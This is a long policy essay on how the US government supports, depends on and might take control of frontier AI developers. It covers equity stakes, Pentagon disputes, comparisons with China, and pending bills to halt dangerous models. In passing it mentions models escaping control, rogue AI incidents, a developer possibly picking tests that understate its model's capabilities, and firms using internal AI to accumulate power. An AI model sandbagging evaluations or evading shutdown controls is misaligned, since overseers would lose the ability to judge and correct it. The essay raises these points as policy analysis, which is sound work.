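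American AI developers have received a lot of this kind of help. In January 2025 President Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. That July he signed orders to speed up federal permits for data centres and to promote exports of American AI systems. In return for permission to sell AI chips in China, Nvidia and AMD must pay the government a percentage of those sales, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*.

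Champion status is different from operational dependence. The US government rescued General Motors in 2009 because it was worried about jobs and parts suppliers, and it could easily have bought cars elsewhere. The government's exposure, E in the model, was close to zero, yet it became the company's majority owner. A small company that maintains one military database may be very hard to replace even though few politicians have heard of it. A frontier developer can be important in both ways. If every agency stopped using ChatGPT, the government would still care about OpenAI's data centres and its effect on the stock market.

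### How Intel's grants became shares

On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. On 22 August Trump announced that Intel had agreed to give the government about 10% of its shares. Fortune (2025) quotes Trump's account of the negotiation: "I think you should pay us 10% of your company."

The government put in no money beyond what it had already promised. Intel announced that the $8.9 billion investment would consist of $5.7 billion in grants not yet paid and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the Defense Department. The government would receive 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, below the market price.

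The shares gave the government little formal power over Intel. It has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. The deal also removed one of the government's existing controls. It freed Intel from the profit-sharing terms on an earlier $2.2 billion in grants, and from the claw-back terms that let the government recover money if Intel broke its promises.

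The government did keep one way to influence Intel's strategy. If Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%, the government can buy another 5% of Intel, roughly 220 million shares, at $20 each. If the shares were trading at $100, that right would be worth about $17.5 billion, mostly at the expense of the other shareholders. Giving up the foundry would cost them more as Intel's share price rose.

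Intel warned investors that the government's stake reduces other shareholders' voting rights and may limit future deals, TechRepublic reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government did not intend to meddle in the business. But some analysts wondered whether other companies would buy more Intel chips to please the president, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025), so even a passive shareholder could affect a company's sales.

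Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% since the government invested, helped by a rally in chip stocks. A rise of that size from the price the government paid would be a profit of about $35 billion. By late September Trump was putting the profit at about $60 billion, which would require a share price of nearly $160. Shareholdings in national champions can also lose money, as the government did on General Motors, where it lost roughly $10 billion. But a president who boasts about a profit has an obvious reason not to damage the company that produced it.

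### Public revenue as an argument for ownership

Four days after the Intel announcement, Lutnick said there was a "monstrous discussion" about taking stakes in defence companies. He claimed that Lockheed Martin got 97% of its revenue from federal contracts and was "basically an arm of the US government". The company reported 73% for 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Lutnick Sparks Rally in Defense Stocks After Ownership Comment* (2025). Semafor's *After Intel deal, White House looks to defense companies* (2025) reports that Trump said he would make deals like Intel's "all day long", while the Republican senator Todd Young saw "clear concerns about precedent".

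Lutnick treats public revenue as a partial claim to ownership. His argument hardly applies to most frontier developers, because their Pentagon awards are tiny compared with their other sales. It applies more to SpaceX, which relies much more on federal revenue. A developer can weaken the argument further by selling more to non-government customers.

On 7 January 2026 Trump signed *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026), an order on defence contractors' payouts to shareholders. In it, he accuses many large contractors of spending money on dividends and share buybacks while delivering weapons late. He bases his argument on what contractors owe the armed forces and does not mention how much of their revenue comes from public funds.

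The order requires the defence secretary to identify contractors that paid shareholders while underperforming, investing too little or giving government work too low a priority. A contractor then has 15 days to submit a plan to fix the problem. If the secretary rejects the plan, he can use the Defense Production Act or the terms of the contract. New contracts must let him stop payouts to shareholders and cap executives' base salaries while a contractor is failing in any of these ways. They must also tie executives' bonuses to results such as on-time delivery rather than to short-term financial targets.

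A government can thus influence how a company spends its profits without owning shares in it. The rules take legal effect through contracts, so a company that depends on government sales has little choice but to accept them. The law firm Reed Smith noted that the order might discourage other companies from working with the department. Most frontier developers could afford to refuse such contracts. If one accepted, the priority rule might matter more than the dividend rules, because a developer short of chips has to decide whether the Pentagon or its commercial customers get them first.

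### The debate about a federal backstop

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the government could provide a "backstop" for financing AI infrastructure, a promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. Friar said a guarantee would make loans cheaper and let companies borrow more.

After an outcry, she said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He did support guarantees for building American chip factories, which would help OpenAI indirectly. In October the company had also asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centres and AI servers.

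David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He said the United States had at least five major frontier developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. This is a good reason not to rescue a particular company, and it resembles the Pentagon's experience with Claude. But Sacks was thinking of a single failure. If investors lost confidence in the whole industry, the developers might all be in trouble at once, and none could readily replace another.

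### Proposals for public stakes in AI developers

The idea of a government stake in OpenAI came largely from the company. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that by June 2026 White House officials had been discussing it with Altman for more than a year. Under the proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that could pay dividends to American households. On 5 June Trump told reporters that the American public could become "a partner with the companies".

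Three days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a much larger plan. Fortune (2026) describes his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act as a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Sanders also wants the government to have seats on the companies' boards. Trump said he and Sanders weren't "that far apart" on the economics.

In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% and wanted other developers to do the same.

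| Company or proposal | Size of the holding | How the government gets it | Power over the company | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% | In exchange for grants | No board seat; votes with the board on most matters | Agreed in August 2025 |
| US Steel | One "golden share" with special rights | As a condition of approving a merger with Nippon Steel | Can veto plant closures and some other decisions | In force |
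| OpenAI's proposal | 5% | As a gift | Not settled | Early talks in July 2026 |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Through a tax paid in shares | Voting shares and board seats | Introduced in June 2026 |

The two AI proposals would give the public very different amounts of money. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*), or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value every year, each person would get roughly $6. Sanders's office estimated that his fund could reach $7 trillion and pay everyone $1,000 a year (Tom's Hardware). For half of the companies' shares to be worth that much, the companies would have to be worth $14 trillion, so the fund would need shares in many more companies than OpenAI and Anthropic.

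The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* interprets OpenAI's offer as a hedge against something larger. The timing makes that plausible. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), OpenAI had just delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request and was preparing to sell shares to the public, when regulatory uncertainty would be especially unwelcome. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios the offer looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour. But Altman first raised the idea long before Sanders's bill or the delay, so neither can have been his original reason.

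Anthropic denied discussing a government stake with the Trump administration, and a source told Reuters the same, according to The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*. The company has proposed other ways to share the gains from AI. It supports publicly backed investment accounts, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to promise economic support to those who lose out, according to a summary of his essay in Fortune (2026). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) presents Anthropic as refusing to take part, but the lack of talks doesn't mean it turned down an offer.

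At the end of September, Trump told TIME that he would not nationalise the leading developers. When asked why the government did not take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Trump had eaten dinner with Amodei the evening before the interview (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

One obstacle to government shareholdings in frontier developers is legal authority. The government obtained its Intel shares under a law that had already provided money for the company. In May 2026, it similarly agreed to give IBM and eight other companies about $2 billion for quantum computing in return for shares. Frontier developers have no comparable grants to convert into shares, and Axios expects that a deal with them would require an act of Congress.

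Giving away 5% of Anthropic has also become more expensive. The stake was worth $48.25 billion in July and about $110 billion by early December, after the company had gone public. Anthropic would now have to justify the gift to its new shareholders.

### Whether a stake protects the company

A government that owns shares in a company loses money when the company does badly, so it has a financial reason to avoid punishing the company. Suppose Larkfield is worth $1 trillion and the state owns 5%. If the defence ministry ends its contract and Larkfield's shares fall by 15%, the state's holding loses $7.5 billion. If replacing Larkfield takes seven months, the ministry's exposure is $7 billion, so the stake would more than double the cost to the government as a whole of ending the contract.

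The ministry might not care about the loss, because it would fall on the treasury or a public fund. But if the fund paid dividends to voters, the head of government might care a great deal. The same financial interest would apply to safety rules. Axios points out that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a stake in whether to limit the release of the company's models.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) calls a government stake of 1% to 5% "political insurance". A developer heading for an enormous valuation may find it cheaper to give up a few shares than to face harsh regulation or a break-up later. Kalash considers this dangerous because a government that owns part of a company may become less willing to investigate it or enforce competition law against it.

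Regulators can develop the same sympathy without owning anything. In a 1971 book, the economist Alfred Kahn argued that a commission responsible for an industry's service has to protect the health of the companies it relies on, and gradually comes to identify their interests with the public's. He later ran the American agency that controlled airline fares and routes, and concluded that the only way to end this was to abolish the agency. Adam Thierer quotes Kahn's argument in an essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The argument is perhaps the best support for the idea that relying on a company makes officials protective of it. But Kahn was describing how regulators shield companies from competitors and financial trouble, and they can do that while closely controlling what those companies do.

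A stake can also let the government intervene directly in a company. The R Street Institute essay reports that the Trump administration used its special rights in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Those rights come from a single golden share, whereas the government's 9.9% stake in Intel comes with an agreement to vote with the board. The government's influence therefore depends more on the rights attached to a holding than on its size.

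In February 2026, an Intel-style stake in Anthropic would not have helped the Pentagon remove the company's two exclusions, because the government would have had to vote with the board on most matters. A golden share with a veto over usage policies might have settled the dispute without a cut-off. It would also have lowered the risk of withholding (p in the model), weakening the case for a full takeover. Anthropic's owners would have kept nearly all of the company's profits but lost the final say over usage policies, which the company had fought to keep.

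A small stake would do little to make a later takeover cheaper. If the state owned 5% of Larkfield, it would still have to buy the remaining shares, worth $950 billion, to take full ownership. Board seats could help the state more, because its directors would learn which employees mattered, how the computing contracts worked and what might go wrong, and this knowledge would lower the takeover loss.

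Kalash proposes that a separate public fund hold any shares, with limited or no voting rights, and that the ministries that buy from or regulate AI companies have no say in the fund. He also recommends contracts that oblige a developer to continue critical public services. Under escrow agreements, which he recommends as well, a third party would keep essential model infrastructure in case the company cannot or will not provide it. Both measures would directly reduce the risk that a developer withholds its services, and a government can ask for them without owning any shares.

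### State support and control in China

The Chinese state gives the country's leading AI companies generous support but very little freedom. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met the prime minister in January 2025 and attended a meeting with President Xi Jinping a month later. In March, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports and could not travel abroad freely. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told prominent AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets.

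The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments were subsidising electricity for large data centres, cutting their bills by up to half, if they used Chinese chips. Officials had earlier encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. According to the same newspaper, the training kept failing, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips to train the model, and it came out late. The state can therefore damage a champion's technology by directing its purchases, much as it might by taking the company over.

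Foreign deals also need state approval. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, began in China and formally moved to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry still opened a review within days.

China also uses small shareholdings to gain formal rights. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of a major Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance's founders and investors still owned the rest, but an official now took part in the subsidiary's decisions.

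The comparison suggests that a government can protect a national champion from foreign competitors and failure while controlling it more tightly than an ordinary company. American support may not lead to the same result, because Chinese companies have no courts where they could bring a dispute like Anthropic's. The United States has so far mostly restricted models and chips rather than researchers' travel, although the Fable 5 directive also briefly affected Anthropic's foreign employees.

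Travel bans on researchers could reduce what a government would lose by taking over an AI developer. A Chinese researcher who dislikes a state-appointed manager can still resign but may be unable to join a foreign competitor. The American government would find it much harder to limit researchers' choices if it took over a developer.

### Arguments for and against nationalization

Thierer opposes both outright nationalization and minority stakes. He argues that if the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support, and developers would put more effort into pleasing politicians. The United States would then lose the experimentation that made its technology companies successful. He is especially worried about speech, because a government with influence over a chatbot's owner could pressure that company over what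 the chatbot tells people. He would prefer to use broad taxes and general regulation to spread the gains from AI or reduce its risks.

Thierer's worry about speech doesn't depend much on shares. In one of his examples, the head of the federal communications regulator threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage, even though the government did not own those broadcasters. His case is stronger against golden shares and board seats than against a small non-voting holding in a separate fund.

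Sacks, who had left his White House post by June 2026, also rejected Sanders's bill. He acknowledged that the bill appealed even to some conservatives and blamed AI executives for talking so much about the technology's risks and so little about its benefits (Fortune, 2026).

Ackerman wants the state to take over the companies completely and pay the owners nothing. He compares advanced AI to a weapon of mass destruction and calls its control a question of sovereignty. He cites, among other evidence, an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. If the danger is close to that large, the benefit of control (G in the model) could outweigh almost any interruption to government services, and the government's dependence on the companies would give their owners hardly any protection.

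The legal part of his proposal is much weaker. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, but the Act no longer lets a president requisition property, and the Fifth Amendment would still require compensation. State ownership alone would also not make the technology safe, because a government that seized a developer to win an arms race might take greater risks than the previous owners did.

Events since March 2026 only partly support Karp's warning that AI companies would be nationalized if they took away office jobs and let the military down. The government cut Anthropic off after it refused the Pentagon's demands, but Trump has since ruled out a takeover of the leading developers. Public anxiety about jobs and the distribution of AI's profits has done more to bring state ownership into American politics. Sanders proposed taking half of every large AI company, including those that had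 given the Pentagon everything it asked for.

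## Whether early entanglement blocks later state control

No American law sets out when the government should take control of an AI developer. If Congress ever passes one, agencies will probably already rely on the companies it covers. Such a company might help set the threshold for a takeover, or supply the information that officials use to judge whether a model has crossed it. Agencies that rely on the company might also be reluctant to invoke the law.

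Waiting can also make it more expensive to cut off a developer. Suppose the defence ministry could replace Larkfield's $1-billion-a-month service in seven months today, but will need 12 months once more of its offices have built on it. Cutting Larkfield off would cost $7 billion now and $12 billion later. Whether this dependence favours or discourages a takeover depends on p and k. If p is 0.5 and k is 0.2, it adds $2.1 billion to the case for a takeover now and $3.6 billion later. If p is 0.2 and k is 0.5, it adds the same amounts to the case against one.

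### Setting the threshold

A trigger has to be based on something officials can measure. The most common choice, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is the amount of computing used to train a model. When he wrote, 10²⁶ calculations had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be more direct, but people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

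A fixed computing threshold leaves a favoured company little room to bargain over a particular model, but it can go out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that first took 10²⁶ calculations would take about 10²⁵ two years later and fall below the threshold. Belfield acknowledges that such advances would weaken the case for his proposals. Someone would then have to choose a new threshold, and the developers would know most about which models it would cover.

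Developers do try to influence such rules. In autumn 2026, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress that specified the level of threatened harm at which the government could block a model. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see its proposals written as a bill (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

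Government sales are a poor explanation for this access, because the Pentagon had spent most of the year removing Claude. Congressional offices more likely wanted Anthropic's technical knowledge, and they might have asked for it even if no agency had bought a licence.

### Supplying the evidence

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use their most advanced systems inside the company first, and perhaps never to release some of them. They found that outsiders know little about this internal use. An official can't apply a capability threshold to a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

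The Pentagon's 2025 agreements ask developers to forecast the risks of their own products, so officials rely on the companies' judgement. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold for state control could choose tests that made its model look less capable, though no developer is known to have done this. Officials' limited knowledge has little to do with sales, since they would know just as little about a developer's internal models, and possibly less, if they bought nothing from it.

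Stix and colleagues propose that developers tell agencies about the abilities and safety of internal models, and suggest that the government could offer access to energy and better security in return. This exchange would help officials apply a trigger, but it would also give the state a stake in the developer's success.

### Reluctance to act

Dependence on a company can make a government reluctant to cut it off. In 2025, officials who had reason to punish SpaceX found most of its contracts too important to cancel. But a developer can't count on this reluctance, since the Pentagon removed Claude even though it expected the process to be painful.

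Officials should be least reluctant to restrict a model before it has many users. In June 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its release, when hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. A trigger that applies before release lets officials act while they have little or no work that would stop without that particular model, though they may already be impatient to use it.

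### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac resisted strong supervision for years, and then the government took control of both within six weeks of a new law. Congress had created Fannie Mae in 1938 and Freddie Mac in 1970, and both later came to have private shareholders. They buy mortgages from lenders, which gives the lenders money for new mortgages. They then bundle the mortgages into securities and promise to pay investors if the borrowers default. By 2008 the two companies owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages, nearly half of the American total.

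The government had never promised to repay the companies' debts, but investors lent to them at low interest rates because they expected a rescue if either company got into trouble. This implicit guarantee helped the companies grow, which made a rescue more likely.

Congress set up a specialised regulator in 1992 but gave it weak tools. The law required the companies to hold capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) equal to only 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed for other investors. It also called for a stricter test based on risk, which the regulator did not finish until 2001. The regulator needed Congress to approve its spending every year, unlike bank supervisors, who controlled their own budgets.

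The companies worked hard to keep supervision weak. They spent more than $164 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. In 2003 and 2004 it emerged that both had misstated their profits, so the regulator had been relying on faulty accounts. While the regulator was investigating Fannie Mae, the company's lobbyists encouraged Congress to withhold part of the regulator's budget until it had a new director.

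In 2005 the House passed a bill to create a stronger regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and a Senate committee approved a tougher version. Freddie Mac secretly paid a consulting firm $2 million to campaign against the Senate bill, which never reached a floor vote. Lobbying was probably not the only reason neither bill became law, since the White House thought the House bill was too weak and many members of Congress valued what the companies did for home ownership.

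Congress acted only after house prices had fallen and the companies were losing billions. On 30 July 2008 President Bush signed a law that created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and expanded the 1992 law's narrow conservatorship power. A conservator runs a company in place of its directors, while the shareholders keep their shares. The new law listed a dozen grounds for appointing one, including unsafe practices, concealed records and losses likely to use up the company's capital. A company could ask a court to remove the conservator, but only after the agency had taken control.

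Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had told Congress that if investors knew the government had enough power to support the companies, it might never have to use that power. The agency took control on 6 September, 38 days after the law took effect. Both companies still had more capital on paper than the legal minimum, so a trigger based on that number alone would have allowed a takeover too late. Their boards consented, knowing the agency was ready to act without them.

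The agency replaced both chief executives. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion and received the right to buy 79.9% of its ordinary shares for almost nothing. The companies kept financing mortgages and eventually drew about $190 billion of public money.

The government's dependence on the companies had helped them delay state control, but it also explains why the government did not let them fail. By September, the risk that the companies would withhold their services was very high, because a bankrupt company might have stopped buying mortgages. The government lost little by taking over, since most employees stayed and investors trusted the companies more with open government support.

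An AI developer would differ from the two mortgage companies, whose charters Congress had written and whose regulator already had examiners who knew the business. The crisis also gave the government an obvious moment to act, whereas a profitable AI developer might alarm officials without ever running out of money. The government would also find it harder to keep the developer's researchers than to keep a portfolio of mortgages.

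### The bills pending in December 2026

The main AI bills before Congress would let the government stop a model, but they contain nothing like the 2008 power to run a company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals as of 4 December: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models.

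Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, would have required the Commerce Department to go to court, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

| Proposal | Who could block a model | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The federal government | A decision that the model is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards to judge it by |
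| MONITOR Act | The federal government | Withholding approval, which every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary | A judgement that the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asked it to | Proof of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |

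If officials are reluctant to act, the MONITOR Act would restrain developers more than Anthropic's draft would. The Act would keep a model unreleased until the government approved it, while the draft would leave a model available until a court blocked it. Even under the Act, agencies that wanted a new model could press the regulator to approve it quickly.

The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency power to halt models, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Jacobs describes the emergency power as covering models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

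The same bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally. This most directly addresses the information gap that Stix and colleagues describe. The other two bills would rely on independent organisations for testing. But if the government's evaluators arrived only with the delayed measures, then for 18 months the secretary could have the power to halt a model but no inspectors to advise on when to use that power.

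The SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre require limits on how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities. Officials could then intervene before a model reached a dangerous threshold. Hashim and colleagues think this power could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

### What Anthropic's draft would have required

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a developer could have used its customers' dependence as a legal argument against blocking its model. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would have had to consider the harm a block would cause to the developer, its users and the public. If blocking Larkfield's model would cost the defence ministry $7 billion and other customers $20 billion, Larkfield could give the judge both figures. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode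 objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

The court would also have decided every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. Developers could have paid these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have had 72 hours to report it. Mowshowitz points out that an evaluator picked by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The government could therefore have struggled to gather the evidence it needed to win in court.

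Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, and accepted that the standard of proof should not be so high that nobody could use the power. He added that the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. That is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's report that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model.

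Mowshowitz would let the government halt a model before arguing about it in court, because some AI disasters could be irreversible. The 2008 housing law likewise let the regulator take control before a company could sue.

Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's experience with the executive branch, which he thinks left the company focused on protecting itself. This is plausible, since the company was still fighting the Pentagon in court. He also thinks the draft has better provisions than the original FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

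So far Anthropic has not controlled the debate. After days of criticism it promised to rewrite the wording that would override state laws, and none of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. Hashim thinks a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems made politicians more willing to regulate. Any of these bills that has not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

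### How governments limit their dependence

A government can also prepare for a later conflict by making each developer easier to replace. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon divided its classified work among several suppliers. In the model, a ready alternative shortens replacement time, which reduces exposure, E. The alternative can also lower p, because a company that knows it is replaceable has less to gain from refusing.

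Suppose four developers each provide a quarter of the ministry's $1-billion-a-month service, and the other three can absorb one developer's work in two months. Losing one developer would then cost $0.5 billion, compared with $7 billion when Larkfield did all the work and took seven months to replace. The government could cut off any one developer more easily, but would have less reason to take it over.

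This protection fails if all four developers refuse the same request, perhaps because their employees share the same objections. It also weakens if one developer pulls far ahead, because the others can then replace only its older models. Mythos gave Anthropic some of this advantage even while the Pentagon was removing Claude. The four developers may also rely on the same cloud company, so a failure there could stop them all.

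An any-lawful-use clause, like the one Anthropic rejected, deals with p rather than E. Toh and Mullins report that the Pentagon's later agreements with other developers appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. But the clause can't make a model good at a task it was trained to refuse. A developer can also decline to sign or renew the contract. And if some employees resign over the uses they have to support, the service may get worse even though the company keeps its promise.

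Civilian agencies have separate rules on lock-in. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, instructing agencies to consider, before signing a contract, how they would leave the supplier. Agencies should ask for portable data, clear prices, and help transferring knowledge to new staff or suppliers. The memorandum also restricts suppliers from using non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent.

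These terms can shorten replacement time, but only if agencies enforce them and practise moving their work. An agency that owns all its documents may still have hundreds of AI agents that work with only one company's product. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, including the classified networks where a cut-off could do the most damage.

Later federal rules have focused more on model outputs. A July 2025 executive order on ideological neutrality in AI requires contracts to make the vendor pay for removing its model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the neutrality terms. Memorandum M-26-04, issued that December, sets out how agencies should apply the order. Charging vendors for removal makes it cheaper for an agency to cut off a model, but the agency still has to wait for a replacement.

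A contractual right to keep running a model would let a government continue its work during a dispute, as the Pentagon did with its installed copy of Claude. This lowers p, because the company can't switch off the current version, and it lowers k, because the model would still work after a takeover even if the researchers left. The right becomes less useful as the model ages, and it is of little use without enough chips and engineers to run the copy.

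A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, could conflict with this right. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies. If such a law applied to copies on government networks, the developer would have to keep a way to shut down a service that the government had tried to put out of the developer's control.

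Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise. They trace its present dependence to the late 1970s, when it began handing more technology development to private industry and lost much of its ability to build weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. They would still let the military buy commercial technology, but would accept higher initial costs and some inefficiency so that the military could develop and oversee the most important parts itself.

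Government engineers could connect a new model faster and would know which tests it had to pass, so E would fall. They could also keep a seized model running if the developer's staff left, which would make a takeover easier and lower k. They could help officials judge whether a model had crossed a threshold without relying on its developer. The government would find it much harder to build a team that could train the next frontier model, partly because developers can offer researchers shares worth far more than a public salary.

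### Whether the government should be able to take over a developer

Some people may welcome a developer that the government can neither replace nor safely seize, because it could refuse to help with mass surveillance or attacks on political opponents, and officials would have no other supplier. Lin's finding that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them shows that it is reasonable to worry about officials abusing their power. Cimino's demand for a meaningful legal standard reflects a similar fear that officials might misuse the power to halt a model.

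However, voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. Toh and Mullins argue that a military that rents its AI has limited ability to oversee the models and data behind life-and-death decisions, and they consider reducing this dependence essential to democratic control. Emil Michael of the Pentagon similarly said that one private company should not set the military's rules, although he was defending the government's freedom to use AI as it chose.

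Stix and colleagues describe a more extreme danger. A company could use advanced AI internally to gain economic and political power without outsiders noticing, until it was strong enough to disrupt democratic institutions. A government that depended on that company might be the least able to restrain it.

Dependence is a poor substitute for legal limits on the state, because it protects a company whatever the company refuses to do. Larkfield could use the government's dependence to reject an illegal order, but it could also use it to reject a safety inspection. Refusing an order would stop the government only until a capable competitor accepted the work. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon found other suppliers.

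A defender of private leverage could answer that courts are unreliable too, since two of them reached different results in Anthropic's case. Officials may also listen to a company they need long before any judge rules. This is a fair argument for having several independent developers that can refuse, but a weaker one for making any single developer impossible to control.

Belfield proposes instead that the United States and its allies train frontier models in partnership with companies. He argues that this could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by large technology companies or by a single state. Several governments would then have a say in how the technology is used, but they might disagree in an emergency. Belfield also expects that building such institutions could take years or decades.

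For dangerous releases, a law could let officials halt a model at once and require a judge to review the decision within days. Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of abuse seriously, prefers a formal process of this kind to the improvised restriction on Fable 5. Letting officials act before a judge reviews the decision would be riskier when the government wanted to compel a developer's help. A developer can restore a wrongly halted model the following week, but officials would still know what they had learned from an illegal surveillance programme after a judge stopped it.
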